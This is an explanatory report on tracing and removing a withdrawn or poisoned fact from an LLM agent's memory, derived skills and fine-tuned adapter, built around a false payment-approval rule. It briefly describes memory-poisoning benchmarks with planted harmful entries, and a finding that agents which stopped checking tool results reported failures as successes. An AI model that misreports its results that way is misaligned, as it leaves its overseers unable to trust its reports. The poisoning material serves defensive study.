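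A test can also wrongly suggest that a deleted item no longer has any influence. Two models scored zero when the requested answer format did not match the format the scoring program read, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. An operator should therefore keep the raw replies and first check that the test can detect an item that has not been deleted.

### Deleting a chat or a memory in ChatGPT and Claude

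Copies also accumulate in ordinary use. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons, shared stores and audit records as places where traces of one memory may remain.

OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information. They also have to check the memory summary, other saved memories, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps for the same information. Deletions can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

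Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* says that Claude saves memories as separate topics while the user is chatting, and that each project has its own memory and summary. Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* promises that a deleted conversation leaves the user's history immediately and the company's back-end systems within 30 days. That promise applies to the conversation, so a user who wants a fact forgotten would also need to check the saved topics and, for work done in a project, the project's summary.

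On both services, a user has to know where a fact may be stored. That is manageable for one person's dietary preference but much harder for a company whose agent has served hundreds of suppliers.

### When old records are worse than none

An operator might decide to leave outdated records in place and rely on newer ones to outweigh them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested this with a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each task. Partway through, the right tool changed without notice. They ran the simulation 50 times, with 160 tasks each time, and measured the share of tasks completed while the old lessons were wrong:

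| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every record active | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clears all memory after a detected failure | 0.796 |
| Retires contradicted records | 0.950 |
| The same system without retirement | 0.211 |

Without memory, the agent sometimes chose the right tool, but with the old records it kept following advice that no longer worked. Retiring those records solved most of the problem without discarding unrelated ones, and the retired records stayed in an archive for auditors. The test used a fixed program as the agent, which isolated the effect of the memory rule but left out a language model's ability to notice a conflict. In a separate test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 0.583 when every record stayed active and 0.890 with retirement, but keeping just the latest value also scored 0.890.

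Zhou and colleagues file each record under a key, which identifies its subject, and count the later evidence that supports it (s) or conflicts with it (f). They estimate the chance that the record still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and retire it when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. They also retire it if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, provided there are at least three recent outcomes. Most of the remaining errors came just after the change, before enough evidence had accumulated.

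This rule would work badly for N1. Suppose the system counted the fourteen payments as support, because each one went through, and the accountant's correction as one conflict. Then q would be 15/17, or about 0.88, and N1 would stay active. The recent success rate would also be too high, since one failure among three or more outcomes leaves it at two-thirds or above. Counting outcomes makes sense when a tool has changed, but a correction from someone with authority over payment policy should take effect immediately.

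Language models can also rely too much on past successes. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. After an unannounced change to the tool, they reported failures as successes and, when the documentation was incomplete, did worse than agents without experience. Checking the result solved this but required extra calls to the model, whereas version labels and pointers to the documentation did not solve it.

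An old record can also become unsafe to follow when no new record contradicts it. The agent may have a note to send a supplier's invoices to a certain manager, and later learn that the manager has left. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit invalidation and describes a system that checks an agent's old memories against later events before the agent resumes work. The system had no consistent advantage when updates explicitly replaced old facts. On a benchmark of implicit changes, its accuracy with one model was 52.3%, compared with 30.0% for the best simpler method. In a smaller comparison, a method that revises stored memories as new information arrives scored 80.6% against the system's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens. The company could reserve this kind of check for notes that affect payments.

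### Scoring the clean-up of a poisoned store

A clean-up can fail by leaving harmful items behind, by deleting useful ones, or by letting the harmful ones return. PurgeBench, a benchmark that Munirathinam developed alongside the memory format, combines these failures in one score. It plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store, runs a recovery procedure and calculates

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

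ER measures how completely the planted entries are removed, UR measures how much useful memory survives, and RR measures how well the entries are kept from returning. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either value is low. Doing nothing gives an ER of zero, and wiping the store gives a UR of zero, so both score zero overall.

A hypothetical procedure removes 18 of the 30 entries (ER = 0.6), keeps 90% of the useful memories (UR = 0.9) and has a resistance to re-emergence (RR) of 0.5. The harmonic mean of ER and UR is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. Multiplying this by RR gives a final score of 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36, so halving RR halves the score, however thorough the first removal was.

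Munirathinam tested seven procedures. The best one, which deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted, scored 0.64. Programs that inspect the content for signs of an attack scored only 0.036, because they check for injected commands and leaked secrets, not plausible false statements. They would probably miss N1 too, but deleting by source would remove it if the company had marked supplier emails as untrusted.

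The planted entries fall into five classes, which Munirathinam calls direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. Deletion by source removed the first four. An entangled entry places a harmful instruction inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure could remove the instruction without destroying the useful part of the memory. S1 has much the same problem, because the agent wrote it and two of its three sources are accurate. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines suspected entangled entries for a person to review.

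These results come from one developer who created the benchmark, the format and the recovery tool, so an independent test would carry more weight.

### Influence that crosses into other channels

PurgeBench cleans a memory store, but the false rule has also spread to a skill and perhaps an adapter. Lin and colleagues study this kind of spread by following one invented private fact, that evening appointments do not suit a user, through booking, learning and withdrawal. The fact can end up in a memory, a rewritten prompt, a set of recorded preferences, a skill or the model's weights.

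The review distinguishes between stopping a model from using an item and removing the item everywhere it is stored. One system, Reglos, adds a note that the user has withdrawn a fact and instructs the model not to mention it. A test can show that the model follows this instruction, but not that the fact has been removed from summaries, backups or weights. In the payment case, an instruction to ignore N1 might work when the agent reads its notes but fail when it loads K1, because K1 contains no reference to N1.

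Deleting K1 from the library may not be enough either, because a running agent may already have loaded it. Lin and colleagues cite work on skills that distinguishes the version an operator selected from the version the agent ran. They also describe a design from Zep that removes dependent skills from search when someone deletes their source, but its evaluation measured task results, not whether the withdrawal worked. Even after the company cleaned every text channel, an agent still running with A1 could write the single-approval rule into a new note.

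There is little evidence on this problem. Lin and colleagues' corpus contains 180 sources, but its direct evidence of protection for one user's retained state comes from controlled memory tests. They found no study that followed a single fact from booking through skill reuse to withdrawal.

Their own small experiments show why an operator can't simply delete everything connected to a bad item. In 24 trials with a memory system called A-MEM, they deleted a source record after five unrelated writes. The exact marker they had planted remained in only one trial, so deleting the source was nearly enough to remove literal copies. Unrelated information remained recoverable in 16 trials. Deleting all linked records instead removed the marker every time, but it also deleted all five original records and left none of the unrelated information. A store built without the marker kept that information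 in 22 trials.

Following the links also requires that they were recorded. The search missed 36.9% of the items derived from the source when Lin and colleagues discarded half of the recorded history at random, and 79.0% when the discarded half was one continuous stretch. A logging failure during the week the agent wrote S1 and K1 could therefore hide most of what came from N1, even if the rest of the log were perfect.

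## Finding and repairing what was derived from a withdrawn item

The company has corrected N1 and now has to deal with S1, K1 and A1. It must find everything the agent made using N1, stop using it, rebuild what is worth keeping, and check each rebuilt item before the agent uses it again. The artifacts can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from one artifact to another if the first was used to make the second. Following the arrows from N1 leads to every item that may contain the false rule.

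The approach is older than language models. As Wang, Liu and colleagues note in *PACMI* (2026), truth maintenance systems, which date from 1979, recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held. Databases update stored query results in a similar way. Those systems could recalculate a result from fixed rules, but a language model has to write a new summary to rebuild S1, and the new summary may contain a new mistake.

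### MemoRepair's procedure

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) describes a procedure that covers all of these steps. It starts when someone deletes an item, corrects it, or changes a tool that stored procedures rely on (a "migration" in the paper). The payment case is a correction, and the set of invalid items, F, contains only N1.

MemoRepair keeps two kinds of arrows. An influence arrow means that the agent used one item to make another. A semantic arrow means only that two items have similar topics, which helps with searching. To find the affected items, the program follows influence arrows alone:

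C(F) = everything reachable from F, including F itself

D(F) = C(F) without F

Here D(F) contains S1, K1, A1 and the transcripts used to train A1. N2 and N3 stay in service because no arrow leads from N1 to them. A note about another company's approval limits would also stay, no matter how similar its wording was.

The program then puts up a barrier that takes everything in C(F) out of service before any repair begins. Without the barrier, repair took about half as long, but the agent could still use every affected item during that time. With the barrier, the accounts-payable agent temporarily cannot use K1, so it has to return to an earlier procedure or pass invoices to a person.

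As a milder alternative, PACMI labels an item "needs verification" when evidence it depends on changes, and ranks it slightly lower in searches. That may be enough for a restaurant recommendation, but demotion alone is too weak for a payment rule.

Next, MemoRepair assigns each affected item a repair mode:

| Mode | When it applies | Example from the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Too little valid material remains | A saved entry stating that a single approval was "in line with policy" |
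| Recompute | A fixed program made the item and can run again | A stored count of invoices that need a second approval |
| Regenerate | A model wrote the item, and enough valid sources remain | S1, from N2, N3 and the corrected N1; then K1, from the new S1 |
| Change the weights | The records show which training examples to forget and which to keep | A1 |

The company has to make the repairs in order. It cannot rebuild K1 until it has a new S1, and it needs a new K1 before it can produce correct transcripts for A1. If a required item cannot be repaired, everything that needs it stays out of service too.

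After selecting which repairs to make, the program carries them out in order and checks each result. An item goes back into service only if it and the items it requires have all passed. A new K1 could be correctly formatted and process invoices faster than a correct version, yet still ask for only one approval. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, checking only the format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only task performance had a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks had no false passes, although they caution that passing does not guarantee correct behaviour in every future situation. The company's own check should include an invoice for $3,200 and reject any K1 that pays it after one approval.

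### Choosing which items to rebuild

Some repairs cost more than they are worth. MemoRepair gives each item a value w and a repair cost c, and sets a weight λ that determines how heavily cost counts. It then chooses the set of repairs with the largest total of

w − λc

subject to the rule that choosing an item means choosing everything it needs. Zhao and colleagues use λ = 0.3. Suppose the company assigns these values and costs:

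| Item | Value | Cost | Net value at λ = 0.3 | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Nothing else under repair |
| K1 | 5 | 4 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 | S1 |
| A1 | 4 | 20 | 4 − 6 = −2 | K1 |

Repairing S1 alone gives −0.5, but K1 depends on it, and repairing both gives 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3. Repairing A1 as well reduces the total to 1.3, and repairing nothing gives 0, so the best choice is to repair S1 and K1 and leave A1 out of service. A program that evaluated each item separately would reject S1 and so lose K1 as well.

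The result depends on λ. If λ is below 0.2, A1 is worth repairing too, and if it is above two-thirds, cost counts so heavily that the company would repair nothing. The company also chooses the values by its own judgement, and the calculation can't correct a poor estimate of what K1 is worth.

With three items, anyone can compare the options by hand. With dozens there are too many combinations, so MemoRepair turns the choice into a minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly and exactly. Imagine a network of pipes between a start and an end. Each item with a positive net value has a pipe from the start, and each item with a negative one has a pipe to the end, with a capacity equal to the size of that value. A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each item to whatever it needs:

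start → K1 (3.8)

S1 → end (0.5)

A1 → end (2)

K1 → S1 and A1 → K1 (unlimited)

The program divides the items between the start side and the end side, and adds up the capacity of the pipes that cross from the start side to the end side. The division with the smallest total puts K1 and S1 on the start side, which cuts only the pipe with capacity 0.5. Leaving the start side empty cuts the pipe with capacity 3.8, and adding A1 to K1 and S1 cuts a total capacity of 2.5. Separating K1 from S1 would cut a pipe with unlimited capacity, so the program never selects a skill without the summary it depends on. Subtracting the smallest total from the sum of the positive values gives 3.8 − 0.5 = 3.3, the same answer as before.

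This works for a fixed λ. If the company instead sets a hard limit on total spending, the problem becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is much harder to solve exactly.

### How much returns to service

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on two collections of agent runs. ToolBench contains calls to online services, with stored results and procedures. MemoryArena contains longer runs with preferences and records of past events. After a source changed, six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent, while MemoRepair left none.

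The zero follows from the design. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the records contained every influence arrow, and the barrier withdraws everything the arrows reach. Simply removing all affected items also scores zero. What the experiment does measure is how many items MemoRepair can return to service and at what cost:

| Collection and event | Returned by MemoRepair | Returned by attempting every repair | MemoRepair's cost, where every repair = 1 |
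|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 36.5% | 38.7% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 17.0% | 18.4% | 0.64 |

These percentages exclude items that MemoRepair had already assigned for removal, so the share of all affected items that returned is the same or lower. Deletion on MemoryArena leaves almost nothing because most records and answers there need the deleted item as an input, whereas a correction supplies a replacement. If the law does not require the company to erase N1, correcting it should therefore preserve more of the agent's later work than deleting it.

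The minimum cut did better than a simpler method that picked items by their ratio of value to cost. The simpler method returned 41.2% after corrections on ToolBench, at a slightly higher cost. It is less clear how much either method helps an agent do its job, because Zhao and colleagues calculate their task score from how many of a task's affected items lack a valid replacement. A better score does not directly show that the agent did better work.

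Even small gaps in the records can leave many affected items untraced, because one missing arrow can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the arrows at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in service. When they deleted 5%, 61.8% did.

### Which arrows matter

These figures count every affected item that stays in service as a failure, even if its content is still true. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a repair system needs the full record. In its main experiment, only about a quarter of the items that depended on the corrected fact were stale, meaning that their stored content was now wrong.

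The researchers simulated a supply-chain assistant in 50 episodes. In each one, the agent received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and used fixed logical rules to answer yes-or-no questions. It stored its answers and used them to answer further questions, in chains up to five steps long. Twenty steps after each wrong fact arrived, the researchers corrected it, followed the recorded dependencies to find the affected answers, and had the agent work those answers out again.

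A separate language model recorded the arrows by listing which memories had supported each answer. Its precision was 0.79, meaning that 79% of the arrows it recorded were real, and its recall was 0.69, meaning that it recorded 69% of the real ones. Chae and colleagues compared this graph with four others. One of them had exactly the same number of true and false arrows at each item, but chosen at random. The stale column gives results for two models acting as the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash:

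| Arrows recorded | Precision | Recall | Answers left stale | Answers reworked per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every real source | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% and 0% | 8.2 |
| Sources chosen by a language model | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.2% and 0% | about 6 |
| Sources that point towards the stored answer | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.8% and 0% | about 6 |
| Sources that would change the answer on their own | 1.00 | 0.42–0.43 | 17% and 14% | 3.3 |
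| Random sources, as accurate as the language model's | 0.79 | 0.69 | 23% and 21% | about 6 |

Precision and recall alone are therefore poor indicators of whether a graph is good enough for repair. The model's graph and the random one have identical scores, but the random graph left at least one stale answer in five.

The difference comes from conclusions with several sources. Suppose the agent counts a supplier as established if at least two of four facts hold: a signed contract, a past payment, a verified bank account and a reference from another customer. The first three hold, so the agent stores "established". Any two of those three are enough to guarantee that answer, whatever happens to the other facts. Chae and colleagues call such a set a certificate. In symbols, a set S of sources is a certificate for the answer f(x) if

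f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S

Suppose the record links the stored answer only to the contract and the past payment. If the company later finds that the bank account was never verified, no link leads from the account to the answer, but none is needed because two facts still hold. If the contract then turns out to be invalid, its link leads the agent to the answer. The agent checks all four current facts, finds that only one holds, and changes the answer.

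A test that removes one fact at a time would record no arrows, because the two remaining facts would still support the answer. After both corrections, the answer would be wrong, but no arrow would lead to it. The replay tests described earlier can miss S1 and K1 for the same reason. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, 21% of the answers had enough support that no single source could change them. A random graph can also fail, because it might link the answer to the bank account and the missing reference, which don't guarantee the answer.

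The language model recorded a certificate for at least 99.8% of the answers that the agent had worked out correctly. Chae and colleagues prove that a certificate is sufficient if the agent calculates every answer correctly, the rules and their sources stay fixed, and each repair uses all the current sources, including those the record omitted. If a correction touches nothing in an answer's certificate, the answer must still hold. If it touches something, an arrow leads from that item to the answer, and the agent recalculates it.

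The simulation also included MemoRepair's selection rule, with every answer given a value of 1 and costs averaging 1. At λ = 0.3 the net value was almost always positive, so the rule kept all 2,659 candidates and saved nothing. Repair then reworked 10.8 answers per episode with the full graph and 6.0 with the language model's graph. The full graph was slightly more accurate with Luna, leaving 0.02 wrong final answers per episode compared with 0.05, and neither graph left any with DeepSeek.

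This is consistent with MemoRepair's poor results with missing arrows, because that test removed arrows at random, while the language model left out arrows that mostly did not matter. Chae and colleagues got a result similar to MemoRepair's when they removed 10% of the real arrows at random, which left about 15% of the stale items out of reach. False arrows were much less harmful than missing ones. They increased the number of reworked answers per episode from 10.0 to up to 18.1, but every stale item remained within reach.

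This probably doesn't help much with N1. S1 contains several separate claims, and each needs its own certificate. N1 is the only source for the claim about approvals, so a record that omits the arrow from N1 to S1 fails however good the rest is. Chae and colleagues saw this in a second experiment, with questions that required looking up one fact to find the next. Almost every arrow mattered, and the language model's graph saved little work. Selective records are useful where the agent weighs several reasons for a conclusion, as with the established supplier.

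Recording the arrows can also use more tokens than it saves. In the main experiment, the model that recorded them used about 100,000 tokens per episode and saved at most about 2,500 tokens of repair. Having the software log the arrows directly took 1.8 milliseconds and 384 bytes.

### Recording sources when the agent writes

Under the simplest rule, described earlier, the harness lists everything in the model's context as a source. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) studies this rule for deletion, which has stricter requirements than correction. A summary can be accurate and still repeat a door code that its owner wants erased, so a record that leads only to stale items is not enough for deletion.

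The Linera system encrypts each memory with a key calculated from the keys of all its sources. When the operator destroys a source's key, the keys of everything made from that source become impossible to calculate. All those items, including copies in backups, become unreadable at once, and no program has to find them.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had a language model write memories from them, and then asked the system to forget the secrets. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file and the current keys could still recover 70 of them. Giving each item its own unrelated key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the secrets into other memories. Linera leaked none when it treated everything in the context as a source of each new memory. When it recorded only the three most similar items as sources, the attacker could still learn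 the topic of 13 secrets, though not the secrets themselves.

Complete records have a high price. If the operator forgets a random share p of the messages, a memory with f source messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being forgotten, a memory that draws on four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving, compared with about 37% for one that draws on a hundred. In the experiment, the model wrote some memories from whole sessions and earlier summaries. These memories traced back to 181.5 messages on average, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of them. When the model wrote from only four messages at a time, 3.8% of the memories were erased.

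Rebuilding recovered most of what the agent had lost. In a smaller test with another model, a score for answering questions from memory fell from 28.5 to 16.1 after the system forgot 1% of the messages, and returned to 26.9 once the model had rewritten the affected sessions. Keeping the context small in the first place takes less work. If the accounts-payable agent writes S1 with three notes in view, withdrawing one note affects only summaries that used or could have used it, but with 200 notes in view, a correction to any of them takes S1 out of service. However, the models copied secrets word for word more often when contexts were small.

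Another option is to have the model name its sources as it writes. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether, a system for agents that remember the results of safety checks. In the paper's example, an agent remembers that a software library passed its check. The library depends on a model, which depends on a signing key. When someone later revokes the key, the notice names only the key, so an agent with an ordinary memory still trusts the library. Tether records what each result depends on and marks the result as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed.

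When users stated the dependencies in the same session as the check, the writing model captured 99.8% of them. Agents using Tether then published 0.3% of the items that had a failure further up the chain, compared with 62% for agents with an ordinary memory. When the dependencies came up in a different session, the rate with Tether rose to 9.4–22.1%.

### Rebuilding the correct content

Finding an affected item is no help if the agent rebuilds it incorrectly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure the two failures separately. They generate a year of records for an invented person and ask a memory system to keep items such as "my important contacts", which the person defines by the number of recent meetings. Then they change a record or the definition. The share of changed items that the system gets right is

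(1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes it misses, r is how often its rebuilt items are right, and a is how often an item is right although the system missed the change.

After a change of definition, a system that detected no changes got 7.5% of the affected items that relied on definitions right. Another system detected nearly every change and had a language model rebuild the items, but it got only 6.7% right. A test of the final answers would have rated the two systems about equally bad, although better detection would help only the first, and only if its rebuilding also worked. None of four openly available models rebuilt more than 25% of such items correctly, while a fixed program with access to the records got at least 91% right. Most of that gap closed when the model wrote a program to calculate the item. A Claude model also came close to the fixed program when it could see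 every relevant record.

These were counting tasks, which are harder for a language model than copying a sentence about approvals. Still, they suggest that the company should not ask a model to rewrite K1's threshold from a new S1. If K1 instead looks up the written policy before each payment, as suggested earlier, it will not need rewriting the next time the policy changes.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found that records based on the sources a model cites revealed every change of definition, but not new information that became relevant after the agent had written the item. If the company adds a policy document next month, no arrow will lead from it to S1, because the document did not exist when the agent wrote S1. Someone therefore has to search for items that a new source affects, as well as trace those that an old source produced.

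### Repair after a failed run

An investigation may also begin with a bad action, before anyone knows which memory was responsible. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a method that works back from an observed failure to the memory operation that caused it, such as a faulty update. The paper notes that testing an early operation by repairing it could require replaying hundreds of later interactions. *LMLineage* (2026) instead estimates how much each source contributed to each sentence an agent produces. In one demonstration, an investigator selected the sentence behind a destructive command and traced it to poisoned text from a web page. Such a tool could help the accountant in the same way, but one demonstration doesn't show how often it finds the right source.

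The dependency-guided rollback that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* takes over once someone has made that diagnosis. Its starting point is a failed run together with a list of the memories known to be faulty. MemoRepair repairs the store, whereas this method also repairs the failed answer. It works in five steps:

1. It builds a graph from the agent's logs that includes memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers.
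2. It finds the step that wrote each faulty memory and follows the arrows forward from there.
3. It keeps any affected item that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. It deletes the faulty memories, sets aside some unsupported ones and marks unsupported steps as invalid.
5. It replays only the invalid steps that could have affected the final answer.

In one example, a customer-support agent had a correct summary giving a refund period of 30 days, but an update changed the figure to 45, and the agent repeated the error to a customer. The method found the update and traced 21 affected items. It deleted the faulty summary, ran the update again and produced the correct answer, while keeping four later memories that had other support.

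Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. They also asked the last question again with the repaired memory to see whether a corrected failure came back:

| Method | Failures corrected | Corrected failures that came back | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| The same, but replaying almost every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |
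| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Clearing all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |

The method corrected the most failures, but more than a quarter of the corrected failures later returned. Failures returned most often where an old memory had survived an update that should have replaced it. The method corrected 94.1% of those cases at first, but 78.1% of the corrected ones failed again. Replaying almost everything mostly prevented this but took four times as many model calls. The weakness may be partly specific to GPT-4o, since only 9.1% and 6.1% of the corrected failures returned with two other models. Each figure comes from a single run.

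The results provide little evidence about items like S1. Of the 143 derived memories that the method evaluated, 141 counted as having independent support, and it set none aside. It succeeded mainly by deleting memories already known to be faulty and repeating the steps that had written them.

In the payment case, the third step would leave the false rule in force after N1 was removed, unless the company had already listed S1 and K1 as faulty. The method keeps an item if even one of its sources is unaffected, and it does not check whether that source supports everything in the item. S1 also draws on N2 and N3, so it would stay in use with the false rule inside it. K1 would stay too, because its arrows lead back through S1 to N2.

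Chae and colleagues observed this failure when they adapted the support check to their supply-chain simulation. The check kept every affected answer because each had at least one untouched source, so the agent made as many errors as with no repair. However, the adaptation left out other parts of the method, and the simulation used rules that combine several facts, whereas the check suits claims that each source supports independently. Wang, Yu and colleagues' results suggest that skipping the check does little harm. Without it, the method corrected 88.0% of failures and still kept 98.6% of the harmless memories, though it used about 14% more model calls. For a rule that controls payments, the company would do better to withdraw every item with an affected source and rebuild S1 from N2, N3 and the corrected N1.

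## Removing what was learned into model weights

The company can rewrite S1 and K1 because both are text. A1 is a file of numbers, and no single number in it holds the approval rule. To withdraw the rule from A1, the company has to undo or replace the training that put it there.

### How a payment becomes a weight update

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a prototype service that keeps training an agent's adapter while the agent works. It runs in a loop:

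1. The agent sends its requests to the service as it would to any hosted model, and the service saves a record of each task, known as a rollout.
2. A checking program gives the rollout a score, or reward.
3. The rollout and its reward go into a replay buffer, which holds recent examples for reuse.
4. A training program draws random batches from the buffer and adjusts the adapter so that the agent is more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.
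5. The service loads the adjusted adapter without stopping the agent.

If the company used such a service and rewarded prompt payment, every invoice that K1 processed with one approval would count as a success.

Each adjustment has the form

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η Σ ∇ℓ(τᵢ, θₖ, rᵢ)

where θₖ is the adapter's weights after k updates, τᵢ is a rollout in the batch, rᵢ is its reward and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of change that most improves the training score for that rollout.

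A note has its own place in a store, but this sum mixes every rollout in the batch into the same numbers. A rollout can also stay in the buffer for up to 25 updates, or 50 with one training method, and can be reused in any of them. Saving each rollout's contribution and subtracting it later would not remove its effect on later updates, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment. The altered agent also produces the next day's rollouts, which become training data.

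### What it would mean to remove the data

The term "unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed systems that could forget chosen data and anything derived from it. Much of the early research responded to the European right to be forgotten, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues recount in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026).

The formal aim is a model distributed as if the data had never been used. Let D be the training data, S the part to forget, and A the training procedure. Retraining without S gives A(D∖S). An unlearning procedure U starts from the existing model and tries to reach the same result with less work. Training involves random choices, so both procedures can produce many different models, and the definition compares their probabilities. For every set R of possible models, it requires

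Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two procedures exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. Suppose R contains the models that would pay a $3,200 invoice after one approval, and retraining produces such a model 2% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, unlearning may produce one at most 3.2% of the time.

A model can meet this definition and still get some of the forgotten examples right, because a retrained model may have learned the same thing elsewhere. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call this aim "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, including examples that nobody listed. If the company lists the transcripts of only ten of the fourteen payments, A1 can still learn the rule from the other four, and perfect untraining would not remove it. The two aims are the same if the company lists every transcript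 that shows the rule. Untraining is the natural aim when one person wants their data erased, but the company needs to remove the behaviour.

There are three routes:

| Route | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Unload the adapter | The base model's original behaviour, if nobody has merged the adapter into it | Everything else the adapter learned |
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint | The new weights never learn from the listed data | Repeating all later updates, and keeping the data and checkpoints to do so |
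| Apply approximate unlearning | No complete removal; the evidence comes from tests | Less computing, but possible damage to other abilities |

Unloading the adapter is the simplest method. It fails if the base model also learned from the bad transcripts, and it does not remove any notes the agent wrote while A1 was running. The company could limit what is lost by training a separate adapter for each kind of task, so that removing the one for approvals would not affect the one for reading invoices.

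### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Suppose the company updated A1 on 90 successive nights and the bad data entered on night 30. The company has to return to the last checkpoint before that night and repeat every update since, leaving out the bad data. With N nights in total and a clean checkpoint from night c, the number of updates to repeat is N − c:

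Checkpoint every night: 90 − 29 = 61

Checkpoint every tenth night: 90 − 20 = 70

The second schedule includes a checkpoint from night 30, but the company saved it after that night's update, so it already contains the bad data. If the data had arrived on night 31 instead, that checkpoint would be clean and either schedule would require 60 updates. Saving every tenth night adds between zero and nine updates, or 4.5 on average if bad data is equally likely on any night, but requires storing nine files instead of 90. Adapters are small compared with whole models, so nightly copies will often be worth the space.

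To restart training, the company needs, besides the weights, the training program's internal state, the replay buffer as it stood on night 29, and the transcripts from the later nights. It also has to check the restored buffer, or a bad rollout could go back into training.

The later transcripts are also a problem because the agent produced them while using an adapter that had learned the false rule. The formal definition takes the dataset D as given and doesn't account for the possibility that S shaped the rest of it. If the company left out only night 30's data, A1 could learn the rule again from any later payment that followed the rule, so the company has to find and remove those transcripts as well.

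Even the harmless transcripts now come from a different version of the agent. Fallah and colleagues correct for small differences of this kind, but in a test with one of their training methods, learning became unstable when rollouts stayed in the buffer for more than 25 updates. Learning from those 61 nights of work may therefore go less well the second time. The company could instead restore the agent from night 29 and let it learn from new payments, which would save computing but lose two months of learning.

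### Training the model to forget

Approximate unlearning continues training from the current weights. A typical method minimises

L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted material, and the second falls as it does better on examples it should keep. The number α balances the two.

Zhao and colleagues compared such methods within MemoRepair. They used what they call a neural skill, an adapter trained on ToolBench data. They measured how far each method suppressed the forgotten examples, how much useful performance survived, and how many repaired skills passed a set of checks:

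| Method | Forget-set suppression | Retained utility | Passed validation | Computing time (LUNE = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| SBU | 86.9% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| OOO | 87.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% | 1.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| SimNPO | 80.4% | 90.7% | 75.8% | 1.2 |
| NPO | 81.7% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |
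| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

LUNE trains a small adapter on examples that replace the unwanted behaviour with the wanted one. It offers the best balance of reliability and computing time here, but about one in seven repaired skills failed the checks. Full retraining failed them about half as often but took more than eight times as long. The extra computing may well be justified for a skill that controls payments.

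The weights and the memory store each needed their own repair. LUNE alone raised suppression from 8.7% to 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used invalid information because the agent could still reach old summaries and procedures. Repairing only the store reduced the use of invalid information to zero but left suppression at 12.5%. Doing both reduced invalid use to zero and raised suppression to 86.4%. The company therefore has to repair A1 as well as S1 and K1, and a successful repair of either the weights or the store is not evidence that the other is repaired.

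### Removed or only hidden

A suppression score measures what a model produces, and a model can stop producing something it still stores. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains how. A language model builds an internal state layer by layer, and a final step called the decoder turns that state into a score for each possible next word. Only the differences between scores affect the words' probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give two words probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. A change in the internal state that raises every score equally therefore has no effect on the output. The paper proves that forgotten information can remain in the internal state in this form while the output reveals none of it.

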